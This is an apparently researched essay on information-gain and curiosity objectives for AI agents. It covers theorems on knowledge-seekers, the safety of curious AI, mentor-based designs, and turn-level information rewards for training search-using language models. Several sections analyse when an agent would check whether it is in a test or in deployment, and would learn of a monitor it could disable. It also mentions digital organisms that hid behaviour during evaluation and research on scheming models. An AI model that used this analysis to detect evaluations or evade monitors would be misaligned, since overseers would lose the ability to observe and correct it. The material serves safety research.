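The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to receive near-maximal reward forever. Without that assumption, the conclusion still holds for every asymptotically optimal agent known at the time. One of these agents uses Thompson sampling and has no information objective, so the danger comes from the requirement to do well in every environment, and seeking information gain is only one way to meet it.

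AIXI has no such guarantee and can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until it switches permanently to 1 at an unknown time, if ever. The agent initially assigns a probability of one half to the switch never happening, and each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's. At the start, trying the uncertain action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If it tries the action at step 100 and receives nothing, the probability that the switch will never happen becomes 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent gives up. It may miss out on much higher rewards, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable behaviour in a dangerous world.

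The theorem as stated doesn't cover a pure knowledge-seeker, because such an agent doesn't pursue reward. The theorem also gives no estimate of when the destruction happens. But it applies to any event that would show up in the agent's history, which could include serious harm to people. An agent that is certain to try everything will eventually try that too, unless it first loses the opportunity.

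### Would a curious AI be safe for people?

When Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023, he proposed curiosity as a safety measure. The blog post *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Scott Alexander, Astral Codex Ten, 2023) quotes his argument that a "maximally curious" AI trying to understand the universe would favour humanity, because humanity is more interesting than its absence, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. Musk preferred this to programming an AI with morality, since someone would have to decide whose morality to use. Jürgen Schmidhuber, the pioneer of curiosity rewards, has argued similarly in interviews that advanced AIs would be fascinated by life and by their origins in human civilisation, at least until they understood them.

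Part of this argument follows from the theory. A knowledge-seeker can't study people who no longer exist, so if it still has much to learn about them, it has a reason not to wipe them out. It avoids traps for the same reason.

Alexander first objects that being interested in something is different from wanting it to do well. Scientists are curious about fruit flies, he writes, "but this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people and simulate the rest. Even if it wanted to observe a flourishing society, it would eventually learn all there was to know and turn to something else.

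The mathematics supports Musk on this last point, since expected information gain tends to shrink as the agent learns. People are hard to predict and keep doing new things, so they might stay valuable to a knowledge-seeker for a very long time. But new events count only if they teach the agent something about its hypotheses, and the agent would compare human society with every other use of the same resources. Musk's conclusion holds only if people living freely remain the best available source of information indefinitely, and neither his argument nor the theorems about knowledge-seekers show that they would.

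Knowledge-seekers also have a reason to intervene. An agent learns nothing by watching an untouched lever, but it can learn what the lever does by pulling it. An experiment on people can also provide information that observation can't, and expected information gain has no term for the harm the experiment does.

Alexander's second objection is that nobody knows how to make an AI maximally curious in the intended sense. Training rewards behaviour that looks curious, but many goals could produce that behaviour. An AI that wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system might explore enthusiastically during training and later destroy the solar system, because an empty one is easier to know completely. Another might value complexity and prefer random noise to people.

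Neither example describes an agent that maximises information gain over hypotheses. KL-KSA does not seek out noise, and emptying the solar system would remove a source of information. The first AI values low uncertainty about the present state of things, and the second resembles Orseau's 2011 agent. The mismatch still supports Alexander's objection, because such objectives can look alike for a long time, as surprisal and information gain did in the mazes of Gruaz and colleagues.

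He also argues that if an AI follows orders, its owner can order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it starts to hurt people. An AI whose ultimate goal is curiosity would treat an order to stop like any other event in its environment, with no special reason to obey it.

Musk has since described the aim as an AI that is "truth-seeking". *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that the plan has already misfired. In 2025, xAI instructed its model Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk described Grok as too eager to please and too easy to manipulate. The episode shows that telling a model to seek the truth doesn't reliably make it do so, but it is little evidence about curiosity, because xAI gave a language model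 an instruction rather than rewarding it for information gain.

The same page argues that a superintelligence that really valued truth above everything else would be lethal, because happy and free people are not an efficient means of producing truths. This restates Alexander's first objection in terms of resources. Both arguments assume an agent with enormous power and a single goal, so they apply less directly to a limited agent for which information gain is one reward among several.

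### Letting a human do the exploring

If exploration is the dangerous part, an agent could leave it to someone else. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes an ideal agent that does this, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). In most episodes, BoMAI chooses the actions that should bring the most reward by the end of the episode. In the others, a human mentor chooses every action while BoMAI watches. BoMAI is more likely to hand over control when it expects to gain more information from watching.

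BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and the episode ends when the operator leaves. BoMAI's effects on the outside world therefore come too late to change the reward it is trying to maximise, so it has no reason to seek power outside the room, even if it knows how.

The agent could still form a false belief that its reward depends on events outside the room. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter give it a prior that penalises world models for using memory, and assume that an otherwise accurate model containing this error needs more memory than a true one. Under this assumption, a large enough penalty makes BoMAI unambitious in the limit with a probability as close to 1 as desired. To support the assumption, they offer what they call a proof of concept, showing that successful agents on a public set of reinforcement learning tasks use more memory in larger environments. They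 offer only informal arguments for the period before the limit. They also acknowledge that BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, which are correct only as far as the operator can check them.

Their result depends on a sealed room, but the same approach to exploration can work without one. In the paper on the destruction result, Cohen, Catt and Hutter introduce Mentee, an agent that can defer to a mentor at any step. They prove that its expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that its probability of deferring falls to zero. If that probability kept rising back above some fixed level, Mentee would gain an infinite amount of information, which is impossible because its initial uncertainty is finite.

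They tested Mentee in 10 × 10 grids where each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that penalized the agent forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than Inq, BayesExp, a Thompson sampling agent and the mentor itself. It deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps. The other three learning agents kept exploring until they fell into traps. This was an easy test for the method, since the traps were the only danger and the mentor knew where they all were.

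A mentor can help even without recognising every danger. Cohen and colleagues point out that a person may never carry out a disastrous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar. Someone asked to approve or veto the agent's own ideas might not see what was wrong with that sequence. But the guarantee covers only exploration. When Mentee acts on its own, it may still generalise badly and destroy itself.

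In both designs, expected information gain determines when the mentor takes over but doesn't affect the actions the agent chooses for itself. Such an agent has no reason to probe its overseers out of curiosity, though it might still do so if that would raise its reward. It also learns much less than KL-KSA, because the mentor demonstrates only the actions it would take itself, and the agent may never find out what other actions would have led to.

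### Knowledge without action

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more radical limit called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. Unlike a knowledge-seeking agent, it would have no drive to improve its beliefs. One part would generate theories that fit the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. It could also serve as a guardrail by estimating how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm.

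A system that chooses no actions has no reason to rewrite its sensors or protect its code. But its answers would still influence the people who read them, and its designers would have to be sure that training had produced accurate probabilities and no hidden goals.

Getting new data is a harder problem, because science depends on experiments, and expected information gain is a standard way to choose them. If Scientist AI ranks possible experiments this way and a person decides which to run, the person can refuse the harmful ones. But if a program automatically runs the highest-ranked experiment, the program and Scientist AI together form a knowledge-seeking agent.

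## When would an information objective reach the agent's own situation?

An ideal knowledge-seeker considers every computable environment, so its hypotheses include ones about the people who run it. A trained agent has a much narrower model of the world, so whether a reward for information gain leads it to investigate its own situation depends on what that model contains and what the agent can find out.

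Suppose an agent can open a record that shows whether the current episode is a test or deployment. The agent considers the two equally likely, and the record is always correct, so opening it has an expected information gain of 1 bit. The first pull of the lever has an expected gain of only 0.531 bits because the lamp is noisy.

The agent earns this bit only if its model represents the difference between a test and deployment, it is unsure which of them it is in, and what it observes after acting depends on which it is in. In the formula I(h ; o | a), h must be among the agent's hypotheses, have some entropy, and affect o.

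Each condition can fail separately. If the model has no variable for test or deployment, the record provides no information about which one the agent is in, although the agent may get a small reward for learning how often each word appears in the record. If the agent is 99% sure it is in deployment, the expected gain is only 0.081 bits. If developers keep the record out of reach and make tests look exactly like deployment, no action can reduce the agent's uncertainty, however large it is.

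Suppose instead that an agent receives only outcome reward, with 1 point for the right action and 0 for the wrong one, and that the right action in a test is wrong in deployment and vice versa. If the agent considers test and deployment equally likely, it expects 0.5 points without the record and 1 point with it, so the value of information is 0.5 points. If it is already 99% confident which one it is in, it expects 0.99 points without the record, so the record adds only 0.01. If the same action is best in both cases, the record adds nothing to the expected reward, even though its information gain at even odds is still 1 bit.

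| The agent's belief | Expected information gain (bits) | Value of information if the best action differs | Value of information if one action is best in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 99% sure of deployment | 0.081 | 0.01 | 0 |
| No such variable in its model | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row describes an agent that plans with its model. A policy trained directly on outcome reward can learn to open the record without any explicit variable, because episodes in which it opened the record earned more reward.

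The two objectives differ even more when the record is unreliable. A record that is right nine times in ten provides 0.531 bits at even odds, the same as the lever. It still provides about 0.025 bits to an agent that is 99% sure it is deployed, but deployment remains the better bet whatever the record shows, so its value of information is exactly zero, as it was for the second pull of the lever.

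High stakes have the opposite effect. Suppose the agent loses 50 points if it treats a test as deployment, while the other payoffs stay the same. An agent that is 99% sure it is deployed expects 0.49 points without a reliable record and 1 point with one. The value of information rises from 0.01 to 0.51 points, while the information gain stays at 0.081 bits. An agent trained only on outcomes can therefore have a much stronger reason to check its situation than one rewarded for information.

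### Facts about the agent as part of the world

An information objective would reach the agent's situation most directly if the agent treated that situation as one more thing to learn about. Designers don't have to list "test" and "deployment" as hypotheses. A network trained to predict what comes next will do better if it distinguishes the two, provided that something it predicts, such as how users reply, differs between them. In PTS-BE, the hypotheses include, by design, questions about what earns reward.

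The information gain from a fact that never changes is soon exhausted, as it was for the lever, but whether the agent is in a test or in deployment can change with every episode. If training mixes the two at random, an agent rewarded for information about the current episode can earn 1 bit in each episode by opening the record. A policy with a memory could learn to look for the record at the start of every episode.

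Many of the bonuses that researchers use, including those in VIME and MAX, reward only information about how the environment works, which could keep them from reaching the agent's own situation. Such a bonus fades once the agent has learned how often it is tested, even though the agent still doesn't know whether the current episode is a test.

The other obstacle is that training may not include any deployment. Suppose the agent starts out treating every mixture of tests and deployment as equally likely, and then sees 98 tests in a row. By Bayes' rule, it gives the next episode a 1% chance of being deployment, and the expected gain from checking the record falls to 0.081 bits. After 9,998 tests, the gain is about 0.0015 bits. An agent that learns correctly from its training would then be almost certain that it was in training, and would earn almost nothing for checking. A language model might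 be less certain, because its training text describes deployed AI systems.

Other facts about the agent's situation do vary within training. One task may use hidden checks and another a human reader, and time limits, permissions and monitoring can also differ. An information bonus is therefore more likely to teach an agent to investigate how the current task works, including how it is scored and what is forbidden, than to investigate whether it is in training.

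### Protecting later learning

An agent rewarded for information can also seek facts about its situation because they help it keep learning. Suppose an archive holds 8 bits of information, and the agent can reach it with either of two tools. A monitor ends the episode at once if the agent uses the wrong tool. Each tool is equally likely to be the wrong one, and a log shows which one is.

If the agent picks a tool at random, it learns 1 bit from seeing what happens and has an even chance of getting the 8 bits in the archive, so it expects 5 bits. If it reads the log first, it learns 1 bit from the log and then 8 from the archive, for a total of 9. Reading the log therefore raises the expected total by 4 bits, although the log itself contains only 1. This increase is the value of information, measured here in bits instead of points.

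The benefit comes a step later, so it counts only for an agent that looks ahead. Judged on the next step alone, reading the log brings 1 bit and trying a tool brings an expected 5. If γ is the weight on the following step, reading the log is better when

1 + 8γ > 5

or when γ exceeds 0.5. A bonus for each step's information gain can therefore encourage or discourage checking for monitors, depending on how far ahead the training algorithm looks.

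In this example, the check makes the agent behave better by its overseers' standards, because it then uses the permitted tool. But if the agent could also disable the monitor, knowing about the monitor would help it do that too. The results on ideal knowledge-seekers avoiding traps and changes to their code support the general argument, but trained agents don't look nearly as far ahead and have much poorer models.

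### Knowing the task in order to do it well

An agent without any information objective can also learn to investigate, because it usually does better when it knows which task it faces. Checking the cue in the T-maze is a small example. Meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many related tasks so that it adapts quickly to new ones, provides larger examples.

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) ran a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, for several episodes in each randomly chosen environment. The network kept its memory between episodes in the same environment, and training maximised the total reward over all of them, with no bonus for information. Duan and colleagues explain that if different environments need different strategies, the agent must act on its belief about which environment it is in. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement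 Learning* (2026) describes the resulting need to explore quickly as implicit in the objective.

One test used slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. With 10 machines and 100 pulls, the network trained on outcome reward averaged 83.5 points, compared with 49.9 for random play and 82.8 for the Gittins index, a method designed for such problems. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network averaged 438.9 points, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index. When Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index, it performed as well as the index, so the network was capable of better exploration than outcome reward had taught it.

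*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) made the agent's belief explicit. One network turns the agent's experience so far into a probability distribution over a latent variable that describes the current task. It is trained so that a second network can use this distribution to predict past and future states and rewards. The policy receives this belief along with the current state. In a small grid with a hidden goal, the agent searched systematically, and from its third attempt onwards it performed as well as an agent that knew the goal's position.

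The belief in VariBAD covers how each task gives rewards, so it includes part of the relevant information about an agent's scoring. But the ideal policy that Zintgraf and colleagues aim to approximate reduces uncertainty "only insofar as it helps to maximise the expected return". That policy would ignore the record whenever the same action was best in both cases.

Rewarding outcomes over several attempts has a similar effect on language models. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with three attempts at each task. After a failed attempt, the model wrote a reflection and tried again from the same starting point. A success on the next attempt counted 0.6 times as much as an immediate one, so an early attempt could earn credit for what it revealed. Success rates were higher than with ordinary reinforcement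 learning on the same number of attempts, by 11 percentage points in Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), 14 in MineSweeper and 19 in a simulated web shop.

The improvement in Sokoban must come from trying plans and learning from mistakes rather than finding hidden facts, because the whole puzzle is visible from the start. The results for MineSweeper and the shop are more relevant, because in both the model has to act to uncover information.

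### When outcome reward fails to teach the agent to look

An agent rewarded for outcomes can fail to learn to investigate, even when investigating would earn it more reward. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, built a 3D task in which an agent had to collect an object of the right colour. A sign behind a barrier showed whether that colour was blue, red or green. The agent had one episode to explore and another to act, and it earned 1 point for the correct object and lost 1 for a wrong one. Guessing among three equally likely colours loses a third of a point on average, so an agent that hasn't read the sign does best to leave the objects alone.

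None of the agents trained only on outcome reward learned to read the sign, and their average reward stayed near zero. Liu and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem. Reading the sign raises the reward only if the agent already knows how to use the information, and it can learn to use the information only if it has read the sign.

Their own method, DREAM, trains one policy to explore and another to act. During training, it has a label for each task, and it learns a short code z that contains only what the acting policy needs to know. The exploring policy's reward at each step is

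r = log q(z | history after the step) − log q(z | history before it) − c

where q is a network that estimates the code from what the agent has seen, and c is a small penalty for each step. Liu and colleagues describe this as the information gain about z. DREAM was the only method they tried that learned to read the sign.

The sign showed which object would earn a point, so it gave the agent information about how the environment scored it. The experiment is therefore close to the example with the record, and it shows that an information objective can train an agent to look up such a fact where outcome reward alone does not. However, the task was simple, each method had three training runs, and the trainers chose what the code should contain. The environment also contained no information about monitoring or about anyone who might stop the agent.

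The values of information in the table assume that the agent already knows how to use the answer, which may not hold early in training because of the chicken-and-egg problem. A policy may at first act the same way whatever the record contains, so opening the record has no effect on the outcome, even though the information gain is 1 bit from the start. A bonus for information gain could therefore establish the habit of opening the record, and outcome reward could maintain it once the policy had learned to use what it found. In that case, removing the bonus later would not remove the habit.

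### When can an observation have value?

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for whether outcome reward could make an observation worth having. The paper represents the agent's problem as a causal influence diagram, a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects. One node stands for the agent's decision, and others stand for its reward and for facts about the world. An arrow from a fact to the decision means that the agent observes that fact before it chooses.

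Let X be an observation, D the decision, O everything else the agent observes, and U the reward that the decision can affect. X has no value if

X ⊥ U | D, O

which means that, given D and O, the graph has no open path along which X could provide information about U. The technical name for this condition is d-separation. If a fact causes both X and U, it links them by an open path, but the path closes if the agent already observes that fact.

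In one example, a university predicts applicants' grades. An applicant's school is worth observing because it affects the quality of their education and therefore their grade. Gender affects neither in this example, so observing it has no value.

In the record example, the kind of episode determines what the record shows. The record can be valuable only if the reward for each action also depends on the kind of episode, directly or indirectly, which creates an open path from the record to the reward. Even then, the record has no value if the agent's instructions already reliably state the kind of episode.

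The graph test can rule out value but can't guarantee it. Everitt and colleagues prove that whenever the graph leaves a path open, some choice of probabilities and rewards makes the observation valuable, but the actual rewards may not. For example, if every action earned 1 extra point in test episodes, the reward would depend on the kind of episode but the best action wouldn't, so the record would still have no value.

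Their test covers a single decision. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends it to several decisions by repeatedly removing arrows that carry no useful information until no such arrows are left. The proof requires that the agent can choose the best rule for each decision without knowing what rules it followed earlier, which is true of an agent that remembers everything it has seen and done.

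Designers can use the test to check a training setup for incentives to investigate. The hard part is drawing the graph correctly. Even if tests and deployment use the same scoring rule, they may differ in the tools available or in how users behave, and any such difference can create a path to the reward.

An information bonus makes this kind of check much less reassuring. The bonus rewards the agent according to how much its beliefs change. Opening the record changes those beliefs, so it affects the reward even if the kind of episode has no effect on the task. Designers would have to exclude the question from the bonus or make sure that the agent couldn't answer it.

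### What singles out facts about the agent?

An information bonus rewards facts about the agent in the same way as any other facts. If a folder contains the record and 20 other files, and each of the 21 settles an unrelated yes-or-no question, the record provides only 1 of the 21 bits available. An agent that simply collects bits would open it along with the other files.

Another experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that such a bonus can lead an agent to explore things it has no use for. In a small grid, coloured buses led to places the agent might need to reach, and grey buses led to places of no use. The full version of DREAM explored only the coloured buses. When the researchers removed the part that discards irrelevant information, the agent wasted its exploration on the grey buses and earned much less reward. This is good evidence that information gain does not automatically direct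 an agent to the facts that matter most.

Facts about the agent can also stand out because they are useful for many purposes. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, and Nick Bostrom in 2012, that agents with very different final goals would share certain intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Better knowledge helps with most of these, so by their argument most agents would want it.

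The value-of-information formula supports a weak version of this claim. If an observation carries no penalty and the agent can ignore it, looking never lowers the expected reward of an agent that updates its beliefs correctly. This holds for any goal, as long as nobody reacts to the agent's looking. But the value can be exactly zero, and most facts are irrelevant to most tasks.

The stronger version depends on facts that would change the best action for many different goals. Facts about who can interrupt the agent are good candidates, because an interruption interferes with nearly any task that takes time. How the lamp works matters only for tasks that involve the lamp. An agent trained on a wide variety of tasks would therefore benefit more often from knowing about its own situation than about any particular object.

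Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, claims that self-preservation, resource acquisition and four other standard intermediate goals can be described as curiosity, empowerment or both. This is a classification rather than a tested prediction, and Kapelko admits that the underlying definition has "rather weak formal grounds". The paper also defines curiosity as a reward for prediction error, so we can infer little about information gain from this claim.

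Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, expect **situational awareness** to raise reward on many training tasks. They define it as a policy's skill at identifying which knowledge is relevant to itself and its context, and applying that knowledge when choosing actions. A model can give better-calibrated answers if it knows the limits of its knowledge, follow requests better if it understands what people usually want from AI systems, and choose plans that are more likely to work if it knows its own capabilities.

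These examples show that outcome reward can favour having such knowledge. They are weaker evidence that it favours looking for it, since a model could learn all three from its training data without investigating anything during an episode. Ngo and colleagues mention a closer case, in which digital organisms (simple programs that copy themselves and evolve) came to recognise when researchers were evaluating them. The organisms stopped their unwanted behaviour during the evaluation and resumed it afterwards. This behaviour evolved through selection for survival, without any reward for information.

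### What would a novelty bonus train?

A novelty bonus would encourage different habits. If the bonus is based on how many times the agent has opened the record, it shrinks with each opening, even if the answer changes at random and the record still provides 1 bit of information about the current episode. A new file on a subject that the agent fully understands would earn the full novelty bonus but provide no information gain.

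A novelty-seeking agent would therefore have little reason to return to a familiar monitoring log, however important the latest entry was.

An agent rewarded for novelty also makes poor use of what it learned in earlier tasks. Liu and colleagues point out that an agent exploring from scratch has to visit many new states to find the rewarding ones, which can take millions of episodes. After training on related tasks, their agent could explore a new task in one episode and solve it in the next, because it had learned which observations would identify the task. Such an agent is more likely to check the right record in an unfamiliar environment than one that seeks whatever is new.

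### From a training reward to a learned goal

A training reward that favours looking at the record may not produce a policy that learns to seek the information in it. A policy rewarded for opening the record might have learned to resolve its uncertainty about the episode, but it might equally have learned to open the first file in the folder. That second behaviour would not help in an environment where the same information was somewhere else.

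Ngo and colleagues describe a failure of this kind, called goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent that earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. Boxes outnumbered keys in training, so another key was always useful. When the researchers made keys more plentiful than boxes, the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need.

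The agent first sought keys as a means to an end, then came to seek them whether or not they were useful. The same could happen with information. An agent trained only on outcomes, in tasks where learning how the scoring worked always helped, might keep investigating the scoring when the answer no longer mattered. Because an agent's goal can differ from what it was rewarded for, an information bonus may not produce a general drive to learn, and outcome reward may not produce an agent that seeks only useful information.

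*Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) shows that two different policies can earn identical reward in training, so the reward doesn't determine which goal a model learns. In its experiments, the outcome depended mainly on traits the researchers had implanted beforehand. By the same reasoning, whether a model comes to investigate its own situation may depend as much on its traits before it was trained with the information bonus as on the bonus itself.

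Some learned goals would make information about scoring especially valuable. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* discusses policies that want to do well in training and evaluations, for instance by getting a high reward in the current episode. It argues that to adapt to a new task, such policies "mainly just need to update their beliefs about what's rewarded". The post describes its analysis as speculative. But if outcome reward did produce such a policy, it would have a reason to find out how it was scored in every task where it was unsure, even if nobody had ever rewarded it for information.

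## How is information gain used to train language models?

A language model that answers questions by searching the web works in turns. In each turn before the last, it writes some reasoning, sends a query and receives the results. In the last turn, it gives its answer. Developers usually train such a model on outcome reward, which scores only the final answer, not the individual searches.

A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same question several times, and each attempt is a rollout. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages:

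A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation cover the group of rollouts. Training makes the choices in rollouts with a positive advantage more likely, and the choices in the others less likely.

Long tasks expose two weaknesses. If every rollout for a question fails, or every one succeeds, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. When the rewards do differ, every turn in a rollout gets the same advantage, so training discourages a good search if the model later misreads what it found. A separate reward for each turn addresses both problems, and information gain is one way to compute it.

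### Paying for progress towards the answer

*Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (IGPO; Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) rewards each turn for making the correct answer more probable. This is **answer-conditioned gain**.

After each turn, the training program takes everything in the rollout so far and adds a line announcing that there is now enough information to answer. It then appends the correct answer from the answer key and reads off the probability that the model gives to each token (a word or part of a word). The model doesn't generate anything at this stage. For an answer a with L tokens, the program calculates the average log probability

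ℓₜ = (1/L) Σ log π(aⱼ | q, turns 1 to t, earlier tokens of a)

where q is the question and π is the model in training. The reward for turn t is

rₜ = ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁

The last turn instead receives an outcome reward, the F1 score, which measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the reference answer. The program normalises the two kinds of reward separately within the group. Each turn's advantage is its own normalised reward plus those of all later turns.

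Later papers describe this reward in different ways, partly because it changed. In the first version, from October 2025, the reward was the rise in probability, exp(ℓₜ) − exp(ℓₜ₋₁), and the program normalised all the rewards together. The ICLR 2026 version uses log probabilities and separate normalisation. Together, the two changes raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 58.7 to 60.2. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes the reward as a rise in the log probability of success, estimated by a verifier or by the model itself. That differs from IGPO's reward, which needs no such estimate because IGPO has the answer key.

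Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to use Google search for up to ten turns and tested them on seven sets of questions. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged an F1 score of 60.2, compared with 51.9 when trained with GRPO. The 3-billion-parameter model improved more, from 32.3 to 48.9, probably because a weaker model more often fails in every rollout. With the information reward alone, the larger model scored 53.5, so most of the improvement came from combining the two rewards.

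The method did worse than GRPO on about 3.6% of test questions. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to questions with several valid answers. For example, one training question asks who wrote *Childhood*, without specifying which book of that title. The model found Nathalie Sarraute, who wrote one of them, but received a reward of −0.81 because the answer key listed a different author.

### What the 2026 versions changed

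In *A²TGPO*, Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) noticed that the first search usually brings a larger gain than later ones because the model starts with no evidence. They therefore compare each turn only with the same turn in other rollouts. They also divide each sum of gains by the square root of the number of terms, so that early turns don't get larger advantages just for having more turns after them. They let training change the policy more on turns with a high gain.

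Their experiments also test IGPO independently, and the results are much less impressive than those in the original paper. On multi-step questions, IGPO scored 1.1 percentage points below GRPO with one model and 0.2 to 0.3 points above it with two others. Chen and colleagues describe the older formula with joint normalisation, so they may have tested a weaker version. They also used a local search engine and counted only answers that matched the key exactly. Even so, the large advantage in the original paper may depend heavily on the set-up.

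*CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) measures information gain with a frozen copy of the original model. This copy receives only the question and the documents that the agent has opened, so the agent can't raise its reward by writing a good guess in its reasoning. Because the copy is frozen, the reward for a given document also doesn't shift as the agent learns.

Dou trained a 3-billion-parameter model to choose documents from a fixed collection. After 50 steps, GRPO and CIGPO had F1 scores of 0.430 and 0.429. GRPO then collapsed because the model began to break the required format, which incurred a penalty of −2. Once every rollout in a group received that penalty, the advantages were zero and the model couldn't recover. By step 200, GRPO scored 0 and CIGPO 0.518. Each group contained only two rollouts, which makes such a tie far more likely than in Wang and colleagues' groups of 16. The result therefore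 supports using turn-level rewards to protect against this kind of collapse, but provides little evidence about how they compare with a stable GRPO run. CIGPO's share of exactly correct answers also fell from 24.2% at step 100 to 15.0% at step 200, even as its F1 score rose.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InfoMem*, apply the idea to an agent that reads a long document in pieces and keeps notes. The program measures the gain by comparing the log probability of the correct answer with and without the final notes. The gain affects the reward only for rollouts that answered correctly, and the program normalises it among them. A correct answer is worth 1 point. The reward rises to 1.2 if the gain is one standard deviation above the average for successful rollouts, and falls to 0.8 if it is one standard deviation below.

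Han and colleagues first checked whether the measure could be used to identify good evidence. They gave a small model one passage that supported the answer and two that AI had altered to remove the support. Ranking the passages by answer-conditioned gain put the supporting passage first almost every time, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.977 (1 is perfect). The best alternative, based on the model's attention, scored 0.792.

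| Method | What measures the gain | Test | Score | Score with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGPO | The model in training | Seven question sets, F1 | 60.2 | 51.9 |
| A²TGPO | The model in training | Multi-step questions, exact match | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| CIGPO | A frozen copy | HotpotQA, F1 | 51.8 | 43.0 at best, 0 at the end |
| InfoMem | The model in training | Long documents (CorpusQA) | 19.5 | 16.4 |

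Scores in different rows aren't comparable because the models and tests differ. InfoMem's improvement comes from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 512 examples. The improvement was about 2 to 3 points on two other tests, and every version scored below 0.3% on a fourth.

Information gain can also guide training without being a reward. The method in *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) is more likely to continue partial attempts that are more informative, so the model trains on more promising examples.

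### Why the gains add up to the same total

Suppose the correct answer is a single token, and its probability rises from 0.1 to 0.3 after one search and to 0.8 after another. The log gains are ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.10 nats and ln(0.8/0.3) = 0.98 nats. They add up to ln(0.8/0.1) = 2.08 nats because the middle value cancels. Any other sequence of searches that takes the probability from 0.1 to 0.8 gives the same total.

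| Probability of the correct answer | First gain | Second gain | Total | Total if the second gain counts 0.9 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 | 1.10 | 0.98 | 2.08 | 1.98 |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.8 | 1.79 | 0.29 | 2.08 | 2.05 |
| 0.1, 0.05, 0.8 | −0.69 | 2.77 | 2.08 | 1.80 |

The turn rewards help training identify which searches were useful, but their total depends only on the final probability the model gives the answer. The agent therefore can't collect extra reward from a detour that leaves this probability unchanged, such as losing confidence in the answer and then regaining it. Adding intermediate rewards like these to guide an agent towards a task is called reward shaping.

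One kind, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policy unchanged. It rewards each step for the rise in some score, but the score must end at the same value whatever the agent did. *TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach with a teacher model that measures the probability of the correct answer, and describes the resulting guidance as policy-invariant. The plain sum above doesn't quite qualify, since a rollout that ends at 0.8 keeps more reward than one that ends at 0.6, even if both give the correct answer. The sum therefore adds a second goal, holding evidence that strongly supports the answer in the key. That goal is close to the task, and InfoMem is designed to reward it.

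Using probabilities instead of log probabilities still makes the gains add up to the final value minus the initial one, since 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.8 − 0.1. This no longer holds under some other design choices, such as discounting later gains. Discounting favours early progress, as the last column shows, and IGPO avoids this by not discounting.

Normalisation is harder to avoid. If the average gain in the group is 0.5 nats per turn, subtracting it from each turn's gain leaves a total of 1.08 nats for the two-turn rollout in the first row. Adding a third turn with zero gain reduces the total to 0.58 nats. A turn with zero gain therefore lowers the total when the average gain is positive and raises it when the average is negative. A²TGPO also divides the gains at each turn by a different standard deviation, so the same number of nats can count for more at one turn than at another.

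CIGPO departs from the sum in another way, by crediting each turn only for its own gain. In the third row, the first search would count as a mistake even if it made the second one possible. An agent trained like this has less reason to look for facts that will only help it later, which could include facts about who is monitoring it.

### What the answer key changes

Answer-conditioned gain is closely related to expected information gain. In the lever example, suppose hypothesis A is true and is the answer in the key. If the lamp lights on the first pull, the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of log₂ 1.8, or 0.848 bits. If the lamp stays dark, the probability falls to 0.1, and the gain is −2.322 bits. Under A, the lamp lights nine times in ten, so the average gain is 0.531 bits, which equals the expected information gain.

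More generally, if the agent's beliefs are well calibrated, its average answer-conditioned gain over many questions equals its expected information gain about the answers. The two can differ sharply on a single question. Bayesian surprise would give the dark lamp 0.531 bits because it rewards any change of belief, whereas answer-conditioned gain penalises the agent for being misled.

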